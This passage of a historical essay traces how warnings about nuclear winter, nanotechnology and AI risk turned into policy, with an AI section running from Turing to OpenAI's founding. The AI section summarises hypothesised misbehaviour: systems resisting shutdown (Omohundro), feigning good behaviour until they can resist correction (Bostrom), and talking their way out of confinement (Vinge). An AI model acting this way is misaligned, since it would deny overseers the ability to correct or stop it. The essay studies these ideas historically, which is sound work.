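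Politics made compromise less likely. Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer". In 1984, physicists and astronomers who supported SDI founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which pressed news outlets to carry more favourable views of the missile shield. Most nuclear winter researchers stayed out of politics, but Sagan's prominence made it easy for opponents to describe the whole field as a campaign for disarmament.

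Nuclear winter also lacked an equivalent of the ozone hole. Only a nuclear war could provide such direct evidence, and by then it would be too late to act on the warning.

### The revival since 2007

In 2007 Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and several colleagues returned to the subject with modern climate models. They found that a war between India and Pakistan could cool the world by about 1.25 °C for several years and reduce global rain and snow by about 10 per cent. They also found that a large war between the United States and Russia could still lower global temperatures by 7 to 8 °C, even though both countries had far fewer weapons than in 1983.

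In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the same kind of war between India and Pakistan and reported no nuclear winter in any of their runs. They used the same climate model as an earlier study that had found serious cooling, but their results differed because less smoke rose into the upper atmosphere in their simulations. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the simulated fire did not resemble the mass fires likely in densely populated cities. In 2020, a team at Livermore found more cooling than the Los Alamos researchers had, but expected it to end sooner than Robock and Toon's group did.

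Different assumptions about how much fuel burns, and whether the fires merge into a firestorm, can explain much of the disagreement over nuclear winter without reference to motives. Ross sees a division between university scientists, who usually find severe effects, and weapons laboratories, which have an interest in keeping nuclear weapons usable. The laboratories do have that interest, but Livermore does not fit this account neatly, because its researchers broadly confirmed TTAPS in 1984 and contradicted Los Alamos in 2020.

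The newer research has had some influence outside the nuclear powers. Malhotra and Jaworek trace the influence of TTAPS through three international conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021. The treaty is binding, and the danger to the climate was one of the arguments for it. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined, so it has not limited the arsenals that Sagan wanted to cut.

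Congress ordered a new study in the defence authorisation act for 2021. The National Academies published the result, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. The committee proposed four scenarios for future research, with one, 150, 400 and 2,000 nuclear detonations. It reviewed existing work but did no modelling of its own, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit. It found especially large uncertainties in how cities would burn, what the fires would emit and how societies would respond. The committee recommended that federal agencies coordinate projects in which different teams run their models on the same inputs to find out why their results differ.

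As Ross notes, researchers largely agree that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. More research could narrow this disagreement, but the abstract for Toon's October 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), says that no federal agency has set up a research programme. Toon has a stake in the subject as a member of TTAPS, but his complaint is about funding rather than whether the theory is true.

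The United Nations is conducting its own review. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to create an independent panel of scientists to examine the physical and social effects of nuclear war, from the first days to decades afterwards. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote in favour, according to Ross, and the United States abstained. The UN's last study of this kind dates from 1988. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists 21 members and a deadline of 2027.

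The panel first met in New York in September 2025. The following April, the UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu, said in a speech that its purpose was to give policymakers and the public a clear account of the consequences of nuclear war (*Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, reports that the panel was still working in November 2026. The panel can assess evidence and recommend further research, but it has no power over any country's weapons.

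## Nanotechnology and Bill Joy's essay, since 1986

In 1986, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described the fear that microscopic machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control. Bill Joy built on that fear when he warned about nanotechnology in April 2000. No government has restricted such machines, and nobody is known to have built one. Governments did later regulate another product of nanotechnology, the tiny particles that manufacturers add to sunscreens, cosmetics and plastics.

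### Drexler's assemblers and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the designer wanted. Living cells already contain similar machines, such as ribosomes, which join amino acids into proteins in the order that genes specify. Drexler thought engineers could build machines that worked with a much wider range of materials and could make almost anything cheaply.

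A single assembler would take far too long to make anything large enough to see, so Drexler suggested having assemblers build more assemblers. He imagined a machine that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. The number of machines would double 36 times in ten hours, turning one into nearly 69 billion. If they had enough raw materials, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

Drexler worried about replicators that could live on materials found outdoors, since machines that needed special chemicals would quickly run out of them. He described artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. This became known as the "grey goo" problem, though the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that "global ecophagy", the eating of the whole environment, is a more accurate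 name.

Drexler considered several ways of halting nanotechnology research and rejected them all. He thought a ban in one country would let a more repressive state take the lead. A worldwide ban would need a clear line between permitted and forbidden work, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical or commercial benefits. Inspectors also could not find microscopic replicators. Like Einstein in 1939, Drexler warned of a terrible danger and urged his own side to develop the technology first. He wanted the democracies to develop assemblers in sealed laboratories and then build "active shields", automated defences that would work like an immune system for the planet. He also co-founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit meant to prepare society for nanotechnology.

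### Joy's essay

Joy read Drexler's book in the 1980s and mostly remembered the good parts. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when a physicist friend told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) judged that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years.

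Joy had two main reasons for thinking that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The first was self-replication, because a single engineered germ or tiny robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. The second was that the new technologies would be easier to obtain. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected these technologies to require little more than knowledge, which anyone could copy. A small group, or even one person, could then do what only states had been able to do. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

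Joy rejected Drexler's shields because they might malfunction and attack the living world they were supposed to protect, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He thought colonising space would leave most people behind, and that the same dangers would probably follow those who went. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment.

### Who could have granted the request?

Joy modelled relinquishment on the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then extended to its other members. But a president could make that decision because the weapons programme belonged to the government. Joy acknowledged that companies were developing the new technologies for profit, so enforcement would require inspections of company laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. He also wanted scientists to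 adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

Joy did not specify which experiments should stop or who should draft the agreement. The essay made success conditional on whether "we could agree, as a species". He did raise the subject at events sponsored by the Aspen Institute, and he proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up through its work with Pugwash. These organisations could arrange discussions, but they had no power to restrict research.

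Joy was unusually well placed to make a narrower request. Sid Karin, director of a national supercomputing partnership, noted in his reply to the essay that Joy had co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee. In January 2000, three months before the essay appeared, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a programme to coordinate and expand federal research. The participating agencies could have attached safety conditions to their grants, as the NIH did after Asilomar.

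The Foresight Institute had already drafted a suitable text, a set of voluntary guidelines under which researchers would not build machines capable of replicating in a natural environment. In the same month as Joy's essay, Freitas published *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, which calculated how fast grey goo could spread. Replicators would give off heat, so fast ones would be easy to detect. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Freitas recommended satellite monitoring and an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life built from non-biological parts. Far fewer people heard his request than Joy's, though it was much narrower.

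### Kurzweil and More on feasibility and cost

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped to alarm Joy, and usually defended him against people who thought the technologies were impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was neither feasible nor desirable. Nanotechnology was the result of many separate efforts to make things smaller, so there was no single project to cancel. In his view, countries and companies that withdrew would ruin themselves economically, and research would continue underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on dangerous skills.

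Kurzweil instead supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, and gave the Foresight guideline as an example. He also favoured Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator would have to receive its instructions from a secure central computer rather than carry them itself, so an escaped machine could not reproduce. Nothing in biology works like this, and Kurzweil thought it was one way nanotechnology could be safer than genetic engineering.

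Kurzweil's evidence that society could cope was weaker. He pointed out that computer viruses did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. Joy had already explained that he found such comparisons unhelpful because a computer virus can, at worst, disable a machine or a network. Kurzweil replied that people would respond much more strongly to a deadly replicator. That is probably true, but a stronger response would do little good if the first accident could not be reversed.

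The philosopher Max More attacked relinquishment on moral as well as practical grounds. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero and argued that partial relinquishment would increase the danger by disarming responsible people. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might avoid an infinite loss. Relinquishment would be equally attractive only if it also required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the risk. More denied that it would greatly reduce the risk, and he argued that it would sacrifice possible cures for diseases that billions of people suffered from.

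Reckless developers could ignore a narrow rule as easily as a broad one, so More's point about partial relinquishment also applied to Kurzweil's alternative. But a narrow rule would have sacrificed very little, because curing diseases does not require machines that reproduce in the wild. Neither critic gave a good reason for governments to reject a rule like Foresight's.

### Brown and Duguid on social feedback

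In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision. They argued that he could see the technology accelerating but not the institutions and movements that might slow it down. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours had since greatly slowed the industry. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable until consumers boycotted them.

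Brown and Duguid argued that forecasters often count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy. Their colleagues at Xerox had simulated molecular machines on computers, but nobody had a detailed plan for building them. Their *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) extended this argument to replication. It argued that any replicator depends on its surroundings, and that early artificial ones would survive only in carefully controlled conditions, so people could contain them by controlling those conditions.

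The argument was strong against grey goo but less convincing as a general reason for calm. Nuclear power and modified crops spread slowly and visibly enough for opponents to organise, whereas Joy feared a sudden breakthrough and an accident that was over before anyone could respond. Social feedback also includes warnings. In their first reply, Brown and Duguid called predictions of disaster "self-unfulfilling prophecies" when they prompt people to prevent the disaster, and they thanked Joy for raising the alarm. Their second reply put more weight on the damage exaggerated warnings can do. Thomas Malthus's forecast that population would outrun food supplies had helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor in nineteenth-century Britain.

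They were right that useful assemblers were decades away, but language models have since overturned their judgement that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the linguistic competence of a five-year-old. At a robotics conference in 2000, experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five. Because the warning combined several technologies, critics could easily dismiss the likelier dangers along with the less likely ones.

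### What Congress funded

Clinton had asked for almost $500 million for the NNI's first year, and federal spending on nanotechnology grew quickly. The programme defined nanotechnology broadly, as work on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, this definition covers assemblers, but also carbon nanotubes, structures folded from DNA, and microscopes that can move atoms. Most of the research had little to do with Drexler's machines.

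In April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on the societal effects of nanotechnology. Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, Foresight's president, discussed molecular manufacturing. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, told the committee how little anyone knew about the effects of engineered nanoparticles on health and the environment, a concern that later led to rules.

President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act on 3 December 2003. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. Congress also required a research programme on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, public discussions such as citizens' panels, and a review by the National Research Council every three years. In the first review, the council had to consider whether responsible development called for standards or guidelines, including on self-replicating machines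 and their release into natural environments.

The Act is the closest thing to an official response to Drexler and Joy. Their warning rates as "funded study" on the outcome scale, since Congress did not limit what anyone could build. Joy's influence on the Act is hard to establish, but its list of subjects for study, which also included defensive technologies and artificial intelligence, closely matches the debate his essay had made famous.

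### Drexler against Smalley

Two days before Bush signed the Act, *Chemical & Engineering News* published four letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. Baum (2003) introduced the letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* and noted that Smalley had long been a leading advocate of a national research programme. Smalley feared that talk of nanotechnology's dangers would reduce public support for it.

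In 2001 Smalley offered two objections to assemblers. An assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, and because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that an assembler, like enzymes and ribosomes, would bring whole reactive molecules together instead of gripping each atom.

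Smalley focused on the comparison with enzymes. Known enzymes work in water, he argued, and biology cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry. If Drexler's machines used water, they could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology". If they did not, Drexler was relying on a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

Drexler answered that computer-controlled conveyors in his factories would carry molecules to fixed devices, with no enzymes or swarms of roaming robots. The devices would press the molecules together in the right position and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Smalley thought this was naive. He argued that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and said he had never seen a convincing argument that the method would work reliably for more than a few reactions. He ended by accusing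 Drexler and his associates of frightening children.

Smalley showed that Drexler had no working chemistry for most of what he proposed, but not that such chemistry was impossible. Drexler asked for an independent scientific review to settle the matter. The House version of the 2003 bill ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final Act ordered one on "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without any machine to position them.

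The National Research Council looked at Drexler's proposals and reported in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what the systems he proposed would achieve, including their speed, error rates and the range of reactions they could carry out. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

### From replicators to nanoparticles

In June 2004, Drexler himself played down grey goo. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) describes a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology* in which he and Chris Phoenix argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing would not require self-replicating machines, and that fixed factories would be safer and work just as well. Drexler still considered runaway replicators physically possible. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" but wrote that advanced nanotechnology raised serious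 concerns. One newspaper had reported him as saying both that there was nothing to fear and that someone might use nanotechnology to make powerful non-replicating weapons.

By then, campaigners and toxicologists were asking about products already on sale. Very small particles of a material can behave differently from larger pieces because a greater share of the material is on the surface, where reactions happen. Cutting a cube one centimetre wide into cubes ten nanometres wide multiplies its surface area by a million. Small particles can also travel deep into the lungs. In the early 2000s, researchers found that carbon nanotubes placed in rodents' lungs caused inflammation and scarring. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials.

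In Britain, concern about grey goo helped bring these questions to the government's attention. Newspapers reported in the spring of 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about it, though he later denied using the phrase. That June, the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the field. In HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005), he said he wanted a regulatory system that would address public concerns and allow responsible development. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of large companies, suspected that he had hoped to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare nanotechnology safe, but the study did not have that effect.

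The two academies published their report on 29 July 2004. They found no evidence that self-replicating machines were feasible in the foreseeable future and dealt with grey goo in an annex. They were much more concerned about nanoparticles. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) calls nanoparticles "one small area of nanotechnologies", but the academies wanted immediate research on their effects and rules to control exposure. They rejected a moratorium but recommended that regulators treat substances in nanoparticle form as new chemicals, factories handle them as if they were hazardous, and safety committees assess them before companies used them in consumer products.

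The government accepted much of this but declined to fund the dedicated research centre the academies had requested. Their report was still influential enough five years later for the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009) to reassess its legacy.

### The rules on nanoparticles

Rules followed over the next sixteen years, starting with a city:

| Place and date | What the rule requires |
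|---|---|
| Berkeley, California, 2006 | Businesses that make or use engineered nanoparticles must report what is known about their toxicity and how they will handle them safely |
| European Union, 2013 (cosmetics) | Companies must mark nano-ingredients on the label and notify the European Commission before selling many products that contain them |
| France, 2013 | Companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams a year of a nanoparticle substance must declare it |
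| United States, 2017 | Companies must give the EPA the information they already have on the production, uses and safety of certain nanoscale chemicals |
| European Union, 2020 (chemicals) | Companies registering a chemical must identify its nanoforms and assess their risks separately |

The 2020 change amended REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, which requires companies to register substances they make or import at a rate of at least a tonne a year. A nanoform is a form of a substance in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Under the change, a company can no longer assume that tests on a coarse powder also show that a nanoform of the same substance is safe.

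These rules are binding, so the nanoparticle warning reached the top of the outcome scale, but they are less strict than that grade suggests. Most require companies to provide information, and none stops a whole class of research. The European rules closely resemble what the academies proposed in 2004, which is good evidence that the warning influenced them. It helped that legislators could amend laws on chemicals and cosmetics instead of inventing a new system for nanotechnology.

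### Assemblers today

Scientists have been able to move individual atoms since 1989, when IBM researchers spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. But they positioned the atoms one at a time on a very cold surface. In 2017 chemists at the University of Manchester reported a molecular machine that they could program to make any of four versions of a product. It worked in solution, responded to chemicals the researchers added, and could not build a copy of itself.

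As of late 2026, no laboratory is known to have built a general-purpose assembler or a desktop factory of the kind Drexler described to Smalley. The 20 years Joy estimated ended in 2020. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to combat poverty and disease by the 2020s, but there is little sign of that. These missed dates do not prove that Smalley was right about the chemistry, especially since governments never funded the large engineering programme that Drexler thought necessary.

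### Why the original warning led to no restrictions

Drexler's supporters often blame the people who promoted the NNI, and there is some evidence for this. Smalley wanted to protect funding, and KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) describes a national policy that excluded molecular assembly. Mark Modzelewski, who led the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, dismissed Drexler's ideas as fantasies. The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, pointed out that politicians were nevertheless attracted by Drexler's vision and thought they were investing in it, so on that account the promoters benefited from his promises while disowning his warnings.

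This could explain why Congress replaced the feasibility study with one on self-assembly, but not why it didn't restrict the research, because Drexler did not want restrictions either. He told Smalley that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament. If his opponents had lost, the result would probably have been a study followed by more funding for assemblers.

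The lack of a specific addressee mattered more. Nobody had the authority to grant what Joy asked for, and he proposed no smaller first step. But naming an addressee would not have been enough to secure relinquishment, since Sagan had addressed two specific governments and they had still kept most of their warheads. A clear request to the agencies in the National Nanotechnology Initiative might have persuaded them to add a funding condition against replicators that could survive outdoors. Scientists would have had little reason to resist the condition because it would not have interfered with any existing research, but for the same reason it would have had no immediate effect.

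The state of the technology therefore seems the most important explanation, though "not feasible" is too strong. Officials could see that no laboratory was close to building an assembler, but they did not know that assemblers were impossible, and the National Research Council declined to say that they were. By contrast, biologists in 1974 were already planning the experiments that Berg's group asked them to defer, and the companies covered by the nanoparticle rules were already selling products.

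Even this explanation does not cover all of Joy's essay. He also feared that someone would engineer a plague, which would not require assemblers and which Kurzweil expected to be possible soon in an ordinary biotechnology laboratory. Relinquishment made no more progress in genetic engineering than in nanotechnology. The breadth of Joy's request and the lack of anyone to grant it explain this better than doubts about the science.

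## Essays on AI risk, 1951–2014

Joy's essay also warned about robots more intelligent than people, a possibility that mathematicians and computer scientists had been raising for half a century. Several well-known texts from 1951 to 2014 argued that intelligent machines might escape human control. Hardly any called for action by anyone in authority, and no government restricted AI research because of them. But they helped create a small field of safety research and influenced the founders of two leading AI companies.

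### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) was a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. Turing, a founder of computer science, argued that a fairly simple machine could learn from experience if a schoolmaster taught it, with one key to signal pleasure and another to signal pain. He thought such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He expected them to take control at some stage, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

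Turing ended the talk there, without calling for any action or saying whether control by machines would be bad, so the talk barely counts as a warning. Few people could have responded to it in print, because the text was still hard to find when a philosophy journal published it in 1996.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained much more carefully what could go wrong. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, started from programs that played checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of learning from past games, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener saw two dangers in such machines:

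- Speed. People might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished. They could have the power to stop it and still not know in time that they should.
- Literal obedience. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules might win on points and destroy the country it was defending.

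Norbert Wiener concluded that if people could not interfere with a machine once it had started, they had better be sure that its purpose was the one they really wanted. Researchers now call this the alignment problem.

Wiener first presented the argument in a lecture to fellow scientists in December 1959. He asked them to use their full imagination to examine where the new techniques might lead. The advice was sensible, but nobody could have said whether a scientist had followed it.

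The lecture attracted some press attention. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper cutting headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that any intentions it seemed to have were those of its programmer. His reply did not answer Wiener's second point, because a machine that follows its programmer's instructions exactly can still do something the programmer never wanted. Four years later, the *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) grouped such fears with Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines.

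I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, explained how machines might suddenly overtake people. In a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he said that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might lead to utopia or to human extermination. He said the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings.

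In a 1965 paper, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

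People who quote the paper often leave out this condition, as Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. They also often omit the paper's opening sentence, which said that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Good was therefore asking for more AI, to help with problems such as the nuclear arms race. In 1998 he wrote in a note for an award ceremony that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", and that international competition made it impossible to prevent machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks only Good's assistant knew it existed.

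### From Vinge to Bostrom

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He called this point the Singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would stop working there.

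Vinge considered three ways of preventing or controlling the Singularity and rejected them all, which left readers who accepted his argument with no reason to ask governments to act. He argued that laws against building machines more intelligent than people would only ensure that someone else built them first. Confinement would fail because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years to devise "helpful advice" that set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals. He suggested paying more attention to "intelligence amplification", in which people and computers work as teams, but he did not want AI funding cut.

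Vinge was too quick to call restraint impossible, although competition is a serious obstacle. Biologists had followed the 1974 moratorium even though breaking it could have given a laboratory a lead over its rivals. But that pause lasted only months, and the commercial and military rewards of AI seemed likely to be far larger.

In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky did the most to develop these warnings. He was a self-taught researcher at the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that later became MIRI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described design features meant to make an AI benevolent. In a later chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he argued that people wrongly expect an AI to resemble a human, although possible minds vary enormously. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined researchers combining working algorithms into a system that they did not deeply understand and wrongly believed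 would be friendly. Both texts were mainly for people who might build AI or study its safety. Yudkowsky wrote that, as of January 2006, he could find no major works on the topic to cite.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion online in 2008. Hanson doubted that a single project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, since innovations usually spread among many competitors.

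The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave another reason for concern the same year in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence. He argued that almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources. A chess-playing robot, for example, would resist being switched off because it could not win games while off. He wanted designers to take these tendencies into account, and his audience was largely people trying to build such systems.

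The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought many of these arguments together in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have a trivial or harmful goal, and that it might behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. He called for research on controlling such machines, more study of strategy, and a larger community of capable people working on both. He also proposed that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Companies and governments could adopt this principle, but he did not present a draft law to any legislature.

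*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter. Its central argument drew heavily on Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro, so the ideas alone cannot explain why it attracted so much more attention than their work. Bostrom's post at Oxford probably helped, as did the timing, because AI had recently begun to work much better.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

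The scientists best placed to respond to these warnings had considered them five years before Bostrom's book appeared. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its terms of reference, which AAAI has kept online, mentioned Good and Vinge. Members were to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines and whether research guidelines would be useful.

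Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. It had 25 members, including the chairs, and most were prominent AI researchers, such as Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. Vinge, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom were not on the panel.

The panel divided into three groups. One considered the pace of progress and fears about loss of control, another nearer-term problems, and the third ethics and law. The groups reviewed earlier writings and exchanged views by email and telephone for several months. On 21 and 22 February 2009, 19 members met at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975.

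That August, the panel's chairs published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), which described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group assigned to these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. The report gave little explanation for that comfort, though it noted that AI researchers found progress in their field somewhat disappointing.

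Even so, the panel supported research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so researchers could work out how likely it was. The panel also recommended preparing for criminals and hostile governments to use AI in computer viruses, before anyone had evidence of such attacks.

The members did not all agree. David McAllester, who chaired the group on loss of control, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that computers would definitely outthink people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. Fortnow described their conversation in the blog post *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester expected the first milestone to be a computer that people could easily converse with, which arrived with the language models of the early 2020s. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University came to the meeting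 thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He said in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that it made him want to speak out more, particularly about the collection of personal data.

The newspaper also interviewed Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 conference. He advised scientists to involve the public before opinions hardened, as opinions on genetically modified food had. The AI panel had copied the biologists' venue but followed their method less closely, meeting in private and intending its outreach partly to reassure people.

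Horvitz and Selman acknowledged that the biologists had faced fast-moving experiments and a moratorium already in force, while AI had progressed gradually. Berg's group was also worried about its own work, whereas Selman recalled in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that warnings about AI had come from outside the field and that panel members found them too alarmist. He reported that about five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because computers were at last learning to see and hear.

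The panel was right that the AI systems of 2009 posed no immediate danger of escaping control. Its reassurance about the long term was weaker, because it rested mostly on the judgement of experts who did not foresee how soon progress would speed up. The New York Times expected a full report later in 2009, but the association's page for the study still lists only the chairs' report and slides from a briefing.

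### A small field and a few institutes

The panel did lead to a lasting programme of study. In 2014 Stanford University agreed to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz had proposed. Horvitz (2014), in a paper of the same name, explained that a standing committee would commission a report every five years. Loss of control was one of 18 suggested topics, and he wrote that studies should address people's anxieties "even if they are unwarranted". The committee could recommend policies but had no power over researchers or companies, so the study does not count as institutional action.

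People who took the warnings more seriously founded their own institutes. The Singularity Institute began in 2000 with the aim of building a superhuman AI, and later turned to safety. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's work as research, education and conferences. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and similar groups followed in Cambridge, England, in 2012 and in the Boston area in 2014.

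These organisations supported people who worked out the arguments in detail, which had been nobody's job when Wiener and Good were writing. Most of the money came from private donors. This work counts as "funded study" on the outcome scale, whereas the essays of the 1950s and 1960s reached only "discussion".

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Some readers responded to the warnings by trying to build advanced AI themselves. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in a 2011 interview for LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had started, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Hassabis and Legg met one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference, which Thiel helped to fund.

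The community around the warnings gave DeepMind useful contacts and money, but the company's founders had other reasons to build AI. Legg said in 2023 that he formed his expectations about human-level AI around 2001, after reading a book by Kurzweil, who was far more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Hassabis has traced his interest to playing chess and programming games as a boy. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, a private promise rather than a public rule.

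The link is clearer for OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and several others founded in December 2015. In February of that year, Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post, he asked governments to regulate the technology.

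Less than three months later, Altman proposed building one in an email to Musk of 25 May 2015, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk was alarmed by Google's purchase of DeepMind, according to his 2024 complaint. Altman's reasoning was the same as that behind Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, with a rival company in place of Nazi Germany. Vinge had also argued that anyone who held back would lose to someone else.

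Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted AI development stopped, so he may have exaggerated. But together with the posts and emails from 2015, the remark is good evidence that the warnings were a major cause of OpenAI's founding.

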